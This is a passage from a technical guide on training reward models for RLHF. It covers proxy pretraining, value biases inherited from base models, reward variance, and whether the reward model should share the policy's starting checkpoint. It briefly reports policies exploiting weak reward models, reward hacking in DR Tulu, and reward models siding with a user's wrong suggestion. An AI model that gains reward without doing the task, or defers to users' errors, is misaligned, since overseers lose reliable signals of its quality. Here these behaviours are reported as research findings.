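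Ordinary web pages can also supply comparisons, without any votes. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut maths web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each passage after the first 512. In a batch of 32 passages, the model had to score each opening higher with its own continuation than with any of the other 31, so one batch gave 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The team calls this reward-based scaling. The model learns whether text follows from what came before, which is related to, but not the same as, answering a question well. The whole run used only 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 passages.

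The wrong continuations have to be hard to rule out. The best gain on RewardBench 2 was 7.7 points when splits could fall in the middle of a sentence, but 0.8 when they had to fall between sentences. Fan and colleagues explain that the first method often puts neighbouring passages from the same page into one batch, so a wrong continuation is at least on the right topic. Larger batches also helped, and the gain with 8 passages per batch was only 1.0 point.

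*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* introduces POLAR, which trains a reward model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. A language model chosen at random from a pool of 184 writes two continuations of a text, and another writes one. The reward model receives one of the first model's continuations as a reference and has to score that model's other continuation above the second model's.

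The argument for this task solves the KL objective for the reward, as DPO does:

r(x, y) = β · log[π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

where π\* is the ideal policy. The reward measures how much more likely the ideal policy is to write an answer than the starting policy, so a model that can tell policies apart has already learned part of what it needs. It still doesn't know which policy people would prefer. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* therefore adds a second stage with 150,000 prompts, for each of which people ranked three answers. The best answer becomes the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. The finished model needs a reference answer for every prompt it scores.

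### Where accuracy improves

Pretraining a reward model on forum data helps most when human labels are scarce. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets, starting from Qwen 2.5 or from WorldPM, their forum-pretrained checkpoint. The table gives the accuracy of the 72B models without and with forum pretraining.

| Test | 7,000 labels (HelpSteer2) | 100,000 labels (UltraFeedback) | 800,000 labels (RLHFlow) |
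|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Rejecting well-written wrong answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Chatbot users' preferences (PPE) | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

The paper reports relative gains, so the "14%" improvement it gives for code is about 8.5 percentage points. Even in maths, the benefit became less reliable with 800,000 labels. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on the test in the table but fell from 87.8 to 86.2 on another. Safety scores hardly changed for the 72B model. For the 7B model, most rose slightly, but one fell by more than two points.

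Before any training on human labels, models of every size got better at rejecting answers with planted errors as the amount of forum data grew, but results on questions with checkable answers depended heavily on model size. The 72B model improved throughout, the 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model didn't improve on any. The 7B checkpoint was still a useful starting point. With the 7,000 HelpSteer2 labels, it raised accuracy on RM-Bench maths from 70.7 to 76.0.

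Training on more forum data didn't steadily improve any of the models on subjective preferences. This limits the method's value, because programs can now check many maths and coding answers directly. Wang, Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that progress on subjective tasks will depend more on better annotation than on more pretraining data.

The 7.7-point gain from web text is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline was close to guessing. It is the peak improvement of Llama 3.2 3B over the same model with an untrained scalar head, which scores about 26 on RewardBench 2. The peak gains were 16.1 points in maths and 5.4 in safety. The final overall scores were 33.2 and 36.2 for the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and 46.2 and 57.0 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B Instruct. Skywork's 3B Llama model scored 74.7. Fan and colleagues didn't train their models further on human labels,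 so we can't tell from their results whether the extra stage would reduce the number of human labels needed.

POLAR's main results combine the effects of pretraining and the reference answer. The 7B model chose the better answer to science and technology questions 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier reward model. But a version without the pretraining reached 77.4%, so the reference answer and the human-ranked data account for most of the gain. Across all tasks, pretraining raised the 1.8B model's average from 72.6% to 74.0% but didn't improve the 7B model's, which was 76.3% with pretraining and 76.5% without it.

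### Best-of-N and policy training

POLAR's pretraining did make a difference in PPO. The table shows the average score of InternLM3 8B Instruct, a chat model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, on 20 benchmarks. It scored 56.5 before PPO.

| Reward model used in PPO | 1.8B reward model | 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with no reference answer | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| With a reference answer | 59.5 | 60.8 |
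| With a reference answer and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 |

At 7B, the pretraining raised the policy's score by 2.4 points but did not improve the reward model's accuracy. A builder who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. However, POLAR's training text came from a pool of models that included 78 checkpoints of the pretrained InternLM3 8B, so the reward model may have been unusually good at recognising this policy's answers. Policies from the Llama and Qwen families also improved with POLAR, but *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* doesn't report those runs without the pretraining.

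WorldPM's extra training stage also improved best-of-64 results on Arena Hard, a chatbot test that a language model grades, with a larger gain for the smaller reward model. With 7,000 human labels, the extra stage raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3 for the 7B reward model and from 88.5 to 89.7 for the 72B one.

Wang, Lin and colleagues also trained a 32B policy against each of two 72B reward models, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same prompt. Both reward models were trained on the same in-house labels, but only one had gone through the WorldPM stage. The policy trained with that model scored higher on in-house tests of code (64.5 against 56.6), creative writing (78.1 against 73.5) and maths (62.4 against 60.1).

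Fan and colleagues tested web-text pretraining by running GRPO with their trained reward model and, as a control, with the same model before training, when its scalar head was still random. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with the trained reward model and to 39.9% with the random one, so the learned reward accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained. The 8B Llama policy started at 42.3% and reached 43.7% with the trained reward model and 42.8% with the random one. Without such a control, a policy's improvement during reinforcement learning is weak evidence about the quality of the reward model.

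### Biases in the proxy data

Forum users tend to upvote longer answers, and a reward model can exaggerate that tendency. Early in its training, WorldPM picked the preferred answer 82% of the time when it was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same while the second slowly rose. More data and larger models reduced the dependence on length, so stopping early to save compute can leave a reward model with a stronger length bias.

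Askell and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained only on the comparisons. The extra stage helped when there were very few human labels, but with more labels the model did worse than one trained without it. They suspected that the model had learned trivial features such as length or the frequency of certain words. Adding the ordinary next-token loss on the better text in each pair solved the problem, and the combination did better than either loss alone.

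Training on noisy comparisons can also lead a reward model to give extreme scores. To limit this, Fan and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of every score. Without the penalty, the reward model improved best-of-N at small N, but at larger N its choices were worse than random picks.

POLAR can favour answers that resemble the reference in wording. In one example from *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A copy of the reference answer scored 0.7. An answer that counted the letters one by one and also reached three scored −6.5, closer to the −9.5 for a wrong answer than to the copy's score. Training a policy with PPO on these scores would push it towards the reference's wording as well as its content.

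### Starting from a released reward model

Few builders could afford to repeat the largest of these stages. POLAR 7B used 912 H800 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting the generation of its training text. Labels from a language model may be a better use of the money. Fan and colleagues estimate that generating and judging the roughly 850,000 pairs in ten well-known preference datasets would cost about $5,700 at GPT-4o's prices, or less than a cent per pair.

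A cheaper option is to download an existing reward model and continue training it on one's own labels. WorldPM reports that, with 100,000 UltraFeedback labels, starting from its 7B checkpoint added 2.6 points on one maths test and 3.6 on another. The builder of the maths tutor has the same number of labels and might see a similar gain, though labels made specifically for maths could leave less room for improvement.

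The publisher may have trained the released model on questions from the builder's test set, because the same preference data is often used for both training and testing. Wang, Lin and colleagues, for example, used HelpSteer2 as a test set in one part of their paper and as a training set in another. If 5% of the test questions overlap with the released model's training data, and the model gets all of those right instead of 75%, its score rises by 1.25 points without the model being any better. That increase is larger than what WorldPM added on several tests with 800,000 labels.

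If the publisher has released the training data, the builder can search it for the test prompts and close copies. Otherwise, the builder should collect new comparisons and, as a control, train an ordinary instruct model on the same labels. If the released reward model beats the control on the public benchmark but not on the new comparisons, its lead may well come from overlap between its training data and the benchmark.

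## Values the reward model inherits from pretraining

Two reward models with the same benchmark accuracy can score answers differently when a question has no correct answer, such as what matters most in life. Some of this difference comes from pretraining, before either model is trained on human comparisons. A pretrained model assigns higher probability to some answer words than to others, and a reward model built from it keeps part of that ordering.

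### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. This method, exhaustive token search, requires scoring about 128,000 tokens for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. Because it covers the whole vocabulary rather than a sample, the top token is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token answer. When they ranked tokens by chat models' next-token probabilities instead, many of the top tokens were common words such as "The" and "A".

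Christian and colleagues ran the search on ten open reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. One developer had built two of these with the same preference data, one from Gemma 2 2B and the other from Llama 3.2 3B. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "freedom". The lowest scores went mostly to violent words and slurs in the Gemma-based model and to fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model. Both models also gave low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that this comes from the preference data, where such words appear disproportionately in rejected answers, so not everything in these lists comes from pretraining.

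When base model was the only predictor, it accounted for about 27% of the variation in how closely two models' rankings agreed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because when Christian and colleagues added each model's RewardBench rank to the regression, rank explained most of the agreement, with a coefficient of 0.69 against 0.05 for the base model. The sample is also small, since ten models give only 45 pairs to compare.

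### Agency and communion

The same researchers and two others followed this up in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (ICLR 2026). This time they used two dictionaries that psychologists compiled and validated. The Big Two dictionary lists words for agency, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and for communion, relationships with other people ("love", "family", "friendship"). The second version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary lists words for authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

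They also varied the question, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word to make 27 versions. Another 27 asked about the worst thing. The same ten reward models, six built from Llama 3 and four from Gemma 2, scored 263 entries from the first dictionary and 2,040 from the second as answers to each of the 54 questions.

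For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect what a model treats as good. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations) were 0.40 to 0.43, which the team calls medium. If the ranks followed a normal curve, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

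Communion words like "love" outnumbered agency words like "freedom" among the ten top-scoring tokens in both the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but the gap was wider in the Gemma-based models. Those averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

The results for moral words were less clear. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher for the greatest thing, and Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher. Only the difference in care words clearly reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity words went in the same direction for both questions, so some of them may reflect which words a model scores highly as an answer to any question. Christian and colleagues had similarly found that common words scored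 higher in eight of the ten models for "greatest" and in seven for "worst".

### Tracing the difference to the starting models

Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, so size could have explained the split. The team therefore compared the probabilities that the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B give to 82 agency and communion nouns found in both vocabularies. The instruct versions showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal for negative questions. So did the pretrained versions, which were trained only to predict text, so preference data can't have created the difference.

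The team also used the formula behind POLAR to express the difference between two language models as a reward. If model 1 is the starting policy and model 2 is the ideal policy, the log ratio log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] is the reward that would have turned model 1 into model 2, apart from the factor β and a constant for each prompt. The two models can be unrelated, as long as model 1 assigns some probability to every answer that model 2 might give.

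Used as it stands, this log ratio puts junk at the top of the list, because it ignores whether either model would ever produce the token. Here is an invented example with Gemma as model 1 and Llama as model 2:

| Token | Probability in Gemma | Probability in Llama | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 5% | 60% | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| A stray piece of code | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | 9.2 | 0.00000005 |

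The code fragment wins on the log ratio, although neither model would write it in practice. The last column multiplies the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (p₁ + p₂) · (log p₂ − log p₁)

To check this score, the team trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer such questions with one of ten authority words, then tested whether eight candidate measures could find those words by comparing the copy with the original. The weighted score was one of the two best overall, and the team preferred it to the other because swapping the two models only flips its sign.

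In the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39. The lowest-scoring token was the asterisks that mark bold text, so the score picks up formatting habits as well as values. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, with models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. The pairings aren't independent tests, because they reuse the same few models.

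Such a log ratio is useful for finding where two candidates differ, but it is a poor substitute for a trained reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that rewards computed from a language model's probabilities tend to generalise worse than those from a scalar head, even with the same data, loss and language model. The log ratio between two publishers' models also hasn't been trained on preferences to serve as a reward.

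### How much preference data closes the gap

To isolate the effect of the starting model, the team trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct. They trained both on the same comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, for two epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. The team saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on each.

With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model did the opposite, raising "families" and "marriages" and lowering "accuracy" and "decision". The ranks settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining between the two models. At 16 pairs per step, a full pass through the data takes about 4,800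 of the 9,578 steps, so the gap stopped closing before the first epoch ended, and the second epoch made little difference.

More comparisons did help, though not for every family:

| Preference data | Models compared | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| 77,000 Skywork pairs | Llama and Gemma | Narrower, but still open |
| 13,000 to 53,000 pairs from Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Still open |
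| 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback | Llama and Gemma | Largely gone |
| 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback | Qwen 2.5 3B and either of the others | Still open |
| More than 630,000 pairs from other sources | Llama and Gemma, with a regulariser | Still large |

Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and its lean seemed to grow during training on the Skywork pairs. The models in the last row come from another group, which used a regulariser to preserve the language model's ability to generate text. The regulariser may also preserve the model's values, so the row doesn't show that 630,000 ordinary comparisons would fail to change them.

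The figure of 100,000 is only a rough guide, because each point is a single trained model and the threshold concerns one pair of value dimensions in one pair of small models. The team also used low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. Training all the weights might shift the values sooner. Larger models might need more data, since the gap in the log ratios grew with model size, but the controlled runs stopped at 3 billion parameters. A builder with the roughly 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2 should still expect most of the inherited ordering to survive.

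### Other traits that depend on the starting model

A much larger dataset doesn't make model families interchangeable. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models that Skywork trained on 26 million curated pairs, one from Llama 3.1 8B and one from Qwen3 8B. They took factual and reasoning questions that each model could judge correctly on its own and added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the Llama-based model sided with the user 31% of the time and the Qwen-based one 24%. When it was right, the figures were 89% and 96%. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers written by their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models do, whatever preference data they were trained on.

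How reward models score different languages is a clearer case of inheritance from pretraining, though it differs less between model families. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages. Scores tended to be higher in languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81) and were lowest in English. The two Llama-based models had more similar patterns across languages (0.59) than models from different families. Across languages, average scores also rose with the backbone's uncertainty about the text (correlation 0.81). Uncertainty can't be the whole explanation, because within a single language, ordinary chat texts that were less predictable to the model tended to score lower.

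Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal this bias. On safety questions, one Llama-based model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones passed the same cut-off score. The Bradley-Terry loss allows this gap because it never compares scores across prompts. The bias affects best-of-N only if the answers to one prompt are in different languages.

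Research on dialect shows the limits of testing reward models with one-word answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports bias against African American Language in reward models' scores for full texts. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, applied the token search to ten reward models and found the opposite for single tokens. Those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than those found only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate". But the search prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, and "Calculate" is an odd answer to that in any dialect. With full questions, the direction varied by subject, with algorithm questions scoring higher in standard English and planning questions higher in dialect. Elle changed the wording of the question and kept the answer fixed, so these gaps may include the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. The average gap also changed sign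 between two Allen Institute reward models, from 0.41 with a base Llama 8B to −0.19 with an instruct version, so a trait can apparently reverse during post-training, even within one model family.

The source of reward models' political lean is less clear. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that several open reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Reward models trained from Pythia, a family of open pretrained models, on datasets of true and false statements did the same in 11 of 12 cases. The study included no second model family trained on the same data, so the lean could come from pretraining or from those datasets.

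*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models' scores for survey answers with the opinions of 60 demographic groups. Overall agreement with people depended mostly on the model, but ranking the groups by agreement gave a similar order across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Adding a group's description to the prompt didn't remove the bias. Some opinions therefore seem common to many reward models, and a comparison between two model families would miss them.

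### Does the policy learn these values?

There is little direct evidence of how these inherited values affect a trained policy. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* argues that the highest-scoring tokens matter most, because training pushes a policy towards high-scoring answers, but it doesn't test this by training a policy. Fein and colleagues didn't train one either.

The nearest evidence comes from *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), which tracked value trade-offs in language models through RLHF. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, that work found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not disappear. These differences concern the values the policy itself started with. A cleaner experiment would train the same policy twice, against two reward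 models that differ only in model family.

In theory, even a small bias in the reward model could matter. With β = 0.05, consistently giving one of two equally good answers 0.1 more reward would multiply its odds by about 7.4 at the optimum of the KL objective. But full answers differ in many ways besides the values they express, so the actual effect could be much smaller.

### What a builder can test

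The test that takes the least compute does not require training a reward model. The builder can prompt each candidate checkpoint with the 54 questions, record the probabilities of the agency and communion nouns, and compute the weighted log ratio for each pair of candidates. The team has released its code and trained checkpoints. For a medical or legal product, the builder should add words and questions from that field, because agency and communion may not be relevant there.

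After training, the builder can score the same word list with the reward model. The 263 Big Two entries and 54 questions make 14,202 short inputs, which should take minutes on hardware that can run RewardBench 2. A full vocabulary search on one or two questions is also worth running because it can find problems the list misses, such as the low scores for minority groups. Raw scores have different scales in different models, so the builder should compare ranks. The builder should also use only words that both vocabularies contain and check that the ranking reverses for negative questions.

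The builder of the maths tutor can compare two families trained on the same data with almost no extra work, because the shortlist already includes Llama, Gemma and Qwen models that will be trained on the same 100,000 pairs. The planned run on half of the pairs will help show whether more data narrows the gap between families. If the gap is much smaller with all the pairs than with half of them, more pairs may close it. If the gap is about the same, the reward model's values will probably depend on the choice of family.

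The builder should check what the word lists suggest against complete answers. For the tutor, the test could use several hundred pairs of equally correct replies to the same student, one encouraging the student to work the problem out alone and the other suggesting a classmate or teacher. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the unknown constant cancels. The builder should then show the pairs to teachers or students, because the two model families may share a bias and neither is a neutral reference. If people split evenly but the reward model scores the replies encouraging independent work 0.5 higher on average, its scores imply that people would prefer those replies about 62% of the time. The builder can choose the family whose margins are closer to people's judgements, or collect more comparisons of this kind and retrain.

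## Matching the reward model to the policy

The tutor shortlist includes the tutor's own SFT model, which may score lower on benchmarks than the other candidates. Developers have initialized reward models from the policy's own model since the early days of RLHF. The early teams gave sensible reasons but little evidence.

### Why early systems shared a starting model

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) fine-tuned a language model on Reddit posts and their human-written summaries. This model generated the first summaries for people to compare, and both the policy and the reward model started from its weights. PPO's value function started from the weights of the trained reward model.

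This arrangement works well with the KL penalty, which the researchers say stops the policy from writing summaries too different from those in the reward model's training data. The SFT model wrote some of those summaries, so a policy that stays close to it will write summaries similar to ones the reward model has learned to judge. But this argument is a reason to train the reward model on the policy's answers, and it applies whatever checkpoint the reward model started from.

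OpenAI started InstructGPT's final reward model from a 6B GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions, according to an appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The main text describes a reward model that started from the SFT model, which makes InstructGPT seem a stronger precedent for matching the reward model to the policy than it is. OpenAI chose the 6B model "mostly for historical reasons" and got similar results when it started from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model. It also used this one reward model for every policy size, so the reward model couldn't have shared a checkpoint with all of them.

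For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, from chat model checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. Otherwise, Meta argued, training could favour hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. If the policy has learned the date of an obscure treaty and the reward model hasn't, the reward model can't distinguish the right date from an invented one, so it may give a confident wrong answer the higher score. Meta did not present its argument about hallucinations as an experimental result.

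### Current practice

Some developers now use a judge unrelated to the policy, while others have the policy judge itself. *DR Tulu* (2025), a model that researches questions and writes long reports, was trained with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) instead trained a single model on example answers and on example judgements that each included a written justification and a score out of five. The table compares five recent systems.

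| System | Source of the learned reward | Relation to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| *DR Tulu* | GPT-4.1-mini | Another developer's model |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Generative reward model built from Qwen3 | Another developer's model |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Reward model built from the team's own SFT model | Same developer's model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Generative reward model built from the SFT version of Ultra | Same SFT model |
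| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy, guided by written rubrics | Same model |

NVIDIA switched to its own model for Ultra because capable policies were exploiting weaker reward models, so it may have needed a stronger reward model more than one related to the policy. For a lab with a very large policy, the policy's own SFT model may be the strongest base available for a reward model.

The reward model's starting checkpoint matters only for the part of training that uses a learned reward. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used standard training algorithms and focused on generating checkable tasks and environments, and it attributes essentially all of the gains to that work.

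*DR Tulu* found that training reward can be misleading when comparing policies with different starting points. A policy that skipped supervised fine-tuning reached a higher training reward than one that had it, but did worse on the final evaluations. The paper suggests that some of this mismatch may be due to reward hacking (gaining reward without doing the task better), since the final evaluations used different judges. Among runs from the same initial model, higher reward usually went with better final scores.

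### RewardBench 2's PPO experiment

Malik and colleagues tested what happens when the reward model and policy don't match. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO against each of 17 reward models. Every run used prompts from the Tulu preference data, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.05, and took two days on 16 GPUs. They then averaged the results of each policy's best checkpoint over nine tasks.

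The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The Allen Institute's DPO version of it, trained on the same Tulu preference data, scored 60.3. The best-of-16 answers came from the same SFT model but were for a different set of tasks, so the last two columns can't be compared.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | After PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu start, Tulu data with or without Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
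| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start, Tulu data with or without Skywork data | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tulu start, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Tulu start, deliberately reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The nine matched reward models improved the policy by an average of 6.0 points, and the three Llama-based ones by 1.5. The reward model with the highest benchmark score added only 0.4 points. One of the models trained on reversed labels did as well in PPO as the best Llama-based model. The original RewardBench also ranks the three Llama-based models highest, so checking it would not have helped the builder avoid them.

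Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B come from the same pretrained model, so they differ in their post-training. The reward model didn't need to start from exactly the same checkpoint as the policy. Two of the nine matched reward models started from the Tulu checkpoint after reinforcement learning rather than from the policy's SFT checkpoint, and the policies trained with them still reached 59.8 and 59.9.

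Unfamiliar answers don't explain the Llama-based models' poor results either, because all three trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The two models trained only on Skywork data started from the right checkpoint but didn't train on those answers. Malik and colleagues attribute these two models' weaker PPO results to the difference between the Skywork prompts and the PPO prompts. But leaving out the Tulu data removed both the policy's prompts and its own answers, so either could be responsible.

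The best-of-16 results make the failure in PPO more puzzling. The Llama-based reward models chose better answers than any of the matched ones, using samples from the same SFT model that learned so little from these reward models in PPO. They could evidently rank the policy's early answers, at least on the test questions. But best-of-16 uses only the order of the scores, while PPO also uses the size of the differences. PPO also changes the policy, so a reward model has to score answers that the SFT model would rarely have written.

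Lowering β to 0.0325 didn't close the gap. At the optimum of the KL objective, that has the same effect as multiplying the rewards by about 1.5, so a small difference in reward scale can't explain the result, although a large one might. The evidence covers only one policy and three reward models from one alternative post-training recipe.

Malik and colleagues advise builders to "take the recipe" of a top reward model rather than its weights, that is, to use the published data and training settings but start from the policy's own SFT model. Making the reward model much larger helps less reliably. In 2024, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* reported that training a 13B policy against a 70B reward model improved some benchmarks but not others.

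### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how a reward model can rank answers well and still train a policy slowly. They measure how widely its scores differ among the answers that the policy is likely to write:

reward variance = average of [r(x, y) − average reward for prompt x]²

Accuracy and reward variance are both averaged over the policy's own answers to the prompt. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while reward variance depends on how far apart the scores are. PPO learns from differences in score, so if all the likely answers have almost the same score, the policy barely changes.

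Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four answers to a maths question:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.00 |
| Step by step and correct | 0.52 |
| Step by step and wrong | 0.48 |
| Short and wrong | 0.00 |

The reward model scores every correct answer higher than every wrong one, so it is perfectly accurate. One policy writes only short answers and another only step-by-step answers, each correct half the time. The reward variance is 0.25 for the short-answer policy and 0.0004 for the step-by-step policy.

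In the simplest form of policy gradient, each answer has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. One update of step size 1 changes the logit by

probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

For the short-answer policy, the correct answer's logit rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the wrong answer's falls by the same amount, so the policy is now correct 62% of the time. For the step-by-step policy, each logit moves by only 0.01, so the policy is correct 50.5% of the time. The KL penalty doesn't affect this first step because its gradient is zero at the starting policy. If the reward model were used to choose the best of several answers, it would do equally well for both policies.

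The step-by-step policy could improve faster with a less accurate reward model. Suppose this reward model scores the correct answer 1 and the wrong answer 0 on 80% of questions, but reverses the scores on the rest. After one update, the policy is correct 62% of the time on the first group and 38% on the second, or about 57% overall. With enough training and no KL penalty, though, the policy would reach 80% with this reward model and 100% with the perfectly accurate one.

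Multiplying all the scores by 25 would give the step-by-step answers a margin of 1, but it would give the short ones a margin of 25. A policy that writes both kinds would then learn much faster from the short answers than from the step-by-step ones. Scaling also multiplies the variance by the square of the factor, so the variances of different reward models are comparable only when their scores are on a common scale.

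Razin and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). If the variance is 625 times lower, as in the example, this minimum time is about 8.5 times longer. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, and that which of two reward models is better can depend on the initial policy. The last two proofs use a simplified policy with a separate logit for every complete answer, and all the proofs assume exact gradients.

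The team tested the theory on a 2.8B Pythia policy. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, served as the gold reward, and its scores determined the preferred answer in each training pair. The team trained five reward models from the policy's SFT model, then made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. On a common scale, the sixth had a variance of 0.11, while the others ranged from 0.31 to 0.63. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but it raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models improved the policy faster than ArmoRM's own scores did, but with longer training, the gains from the trained models levelled off sooner.

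After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Variance and accuracy combined had a correlation of 0.94, while accuracy alone had a negative correlation. The negative correlation shouldn't be read as a general rule, because the team tested only a handful of reward models and designed one to be accurate but slow.

High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues also trained Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models, and which one worked best depended on the policy. A reward model built from Gemma 2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores. Because it was inaccurate, the gold reward didn't rise to match.

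Low reward variance might explain the Llama-based models' results on RewardBench 2, where they ranked answers well but training on their rewards improved the policy little. Malik and colleagues report accuracy and final scores but not variances, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Risks of a shared starting model

Meta's argument about shared knowledge also applies to shared mistakes. If the tutor model has learned a false rule for simplifying square roots, a reward model with the same starting weights has probably learned it too. Unless the preference data corrects the mistake, the reward model may score the faulty step as correct, and PPO will then reinforce it.

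The size of this problem is unclear. In Malik and colleagues' runs, any harm from shared mistakes was smaller than the benefit of matching, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two. To check for shared mistakes, a builder could find questions that the policy usually gets wrong and pair one of its rare correct answers with a common wrong one. The builder could then compare a reward model trained from the policy's own SFT model with one from another family. If the two do equally well on ordinary pairs, but the first picks the correct answer much less often on these pairs, shared mistakes are a likely cause. Combining reward models with different pretraining might then help.

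There is better evidence that reward models slightly prefer answers from their own model family. Malik and colleagues found a statistically significant preference when reward models scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. All the reward models scored the same texts, so the quality of the answers can't explain the preference. Training data also contributed, since reward models trained on Tulu data ranked Tulu answers higher than those trained on Skywork data did.

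This bias is less serious in PPO than when a reward model compares answers from different language models, for example to decide whether the tutor is better than a competitor. In PPO, all the answers come from the policy, so a bonus they all receive cancels out. The bias could still keep the policy from learning a better answer if that answer is in an unfamiliar style.

### Different tokenizers

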